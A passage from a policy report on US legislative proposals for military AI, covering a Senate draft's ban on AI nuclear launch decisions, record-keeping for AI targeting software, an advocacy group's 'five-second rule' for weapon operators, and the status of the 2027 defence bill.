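It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would extend the ban to choosing nuclear targets.

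The requirement to keep records may be the most valuable of these provisions. An inspector investigating a strike could see why the software proposed a building as a target, which no developer can learn from its own classifiers. The rules would also apply whichever company supplied the model. But the draft does not ban autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The testing office that would check these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills, so OpenAI's amended contract may cover purchased data more fully than the bill would.

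Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to add a "five-second rule" that guarantees the operator of an AI weapon at least a few seconds to think, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. The rule could help a crew facing incoming drones. It would do very little for target lists, since the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name would have complied with it.

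The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill in early June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed a version, while the Senate's was still the committee draft (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Congress does not appear to have passed a final bill by early December. The House text leaves most of the detail on autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, so the Senate committee's rules could still be dropped when the two chambers agree on a final bill.
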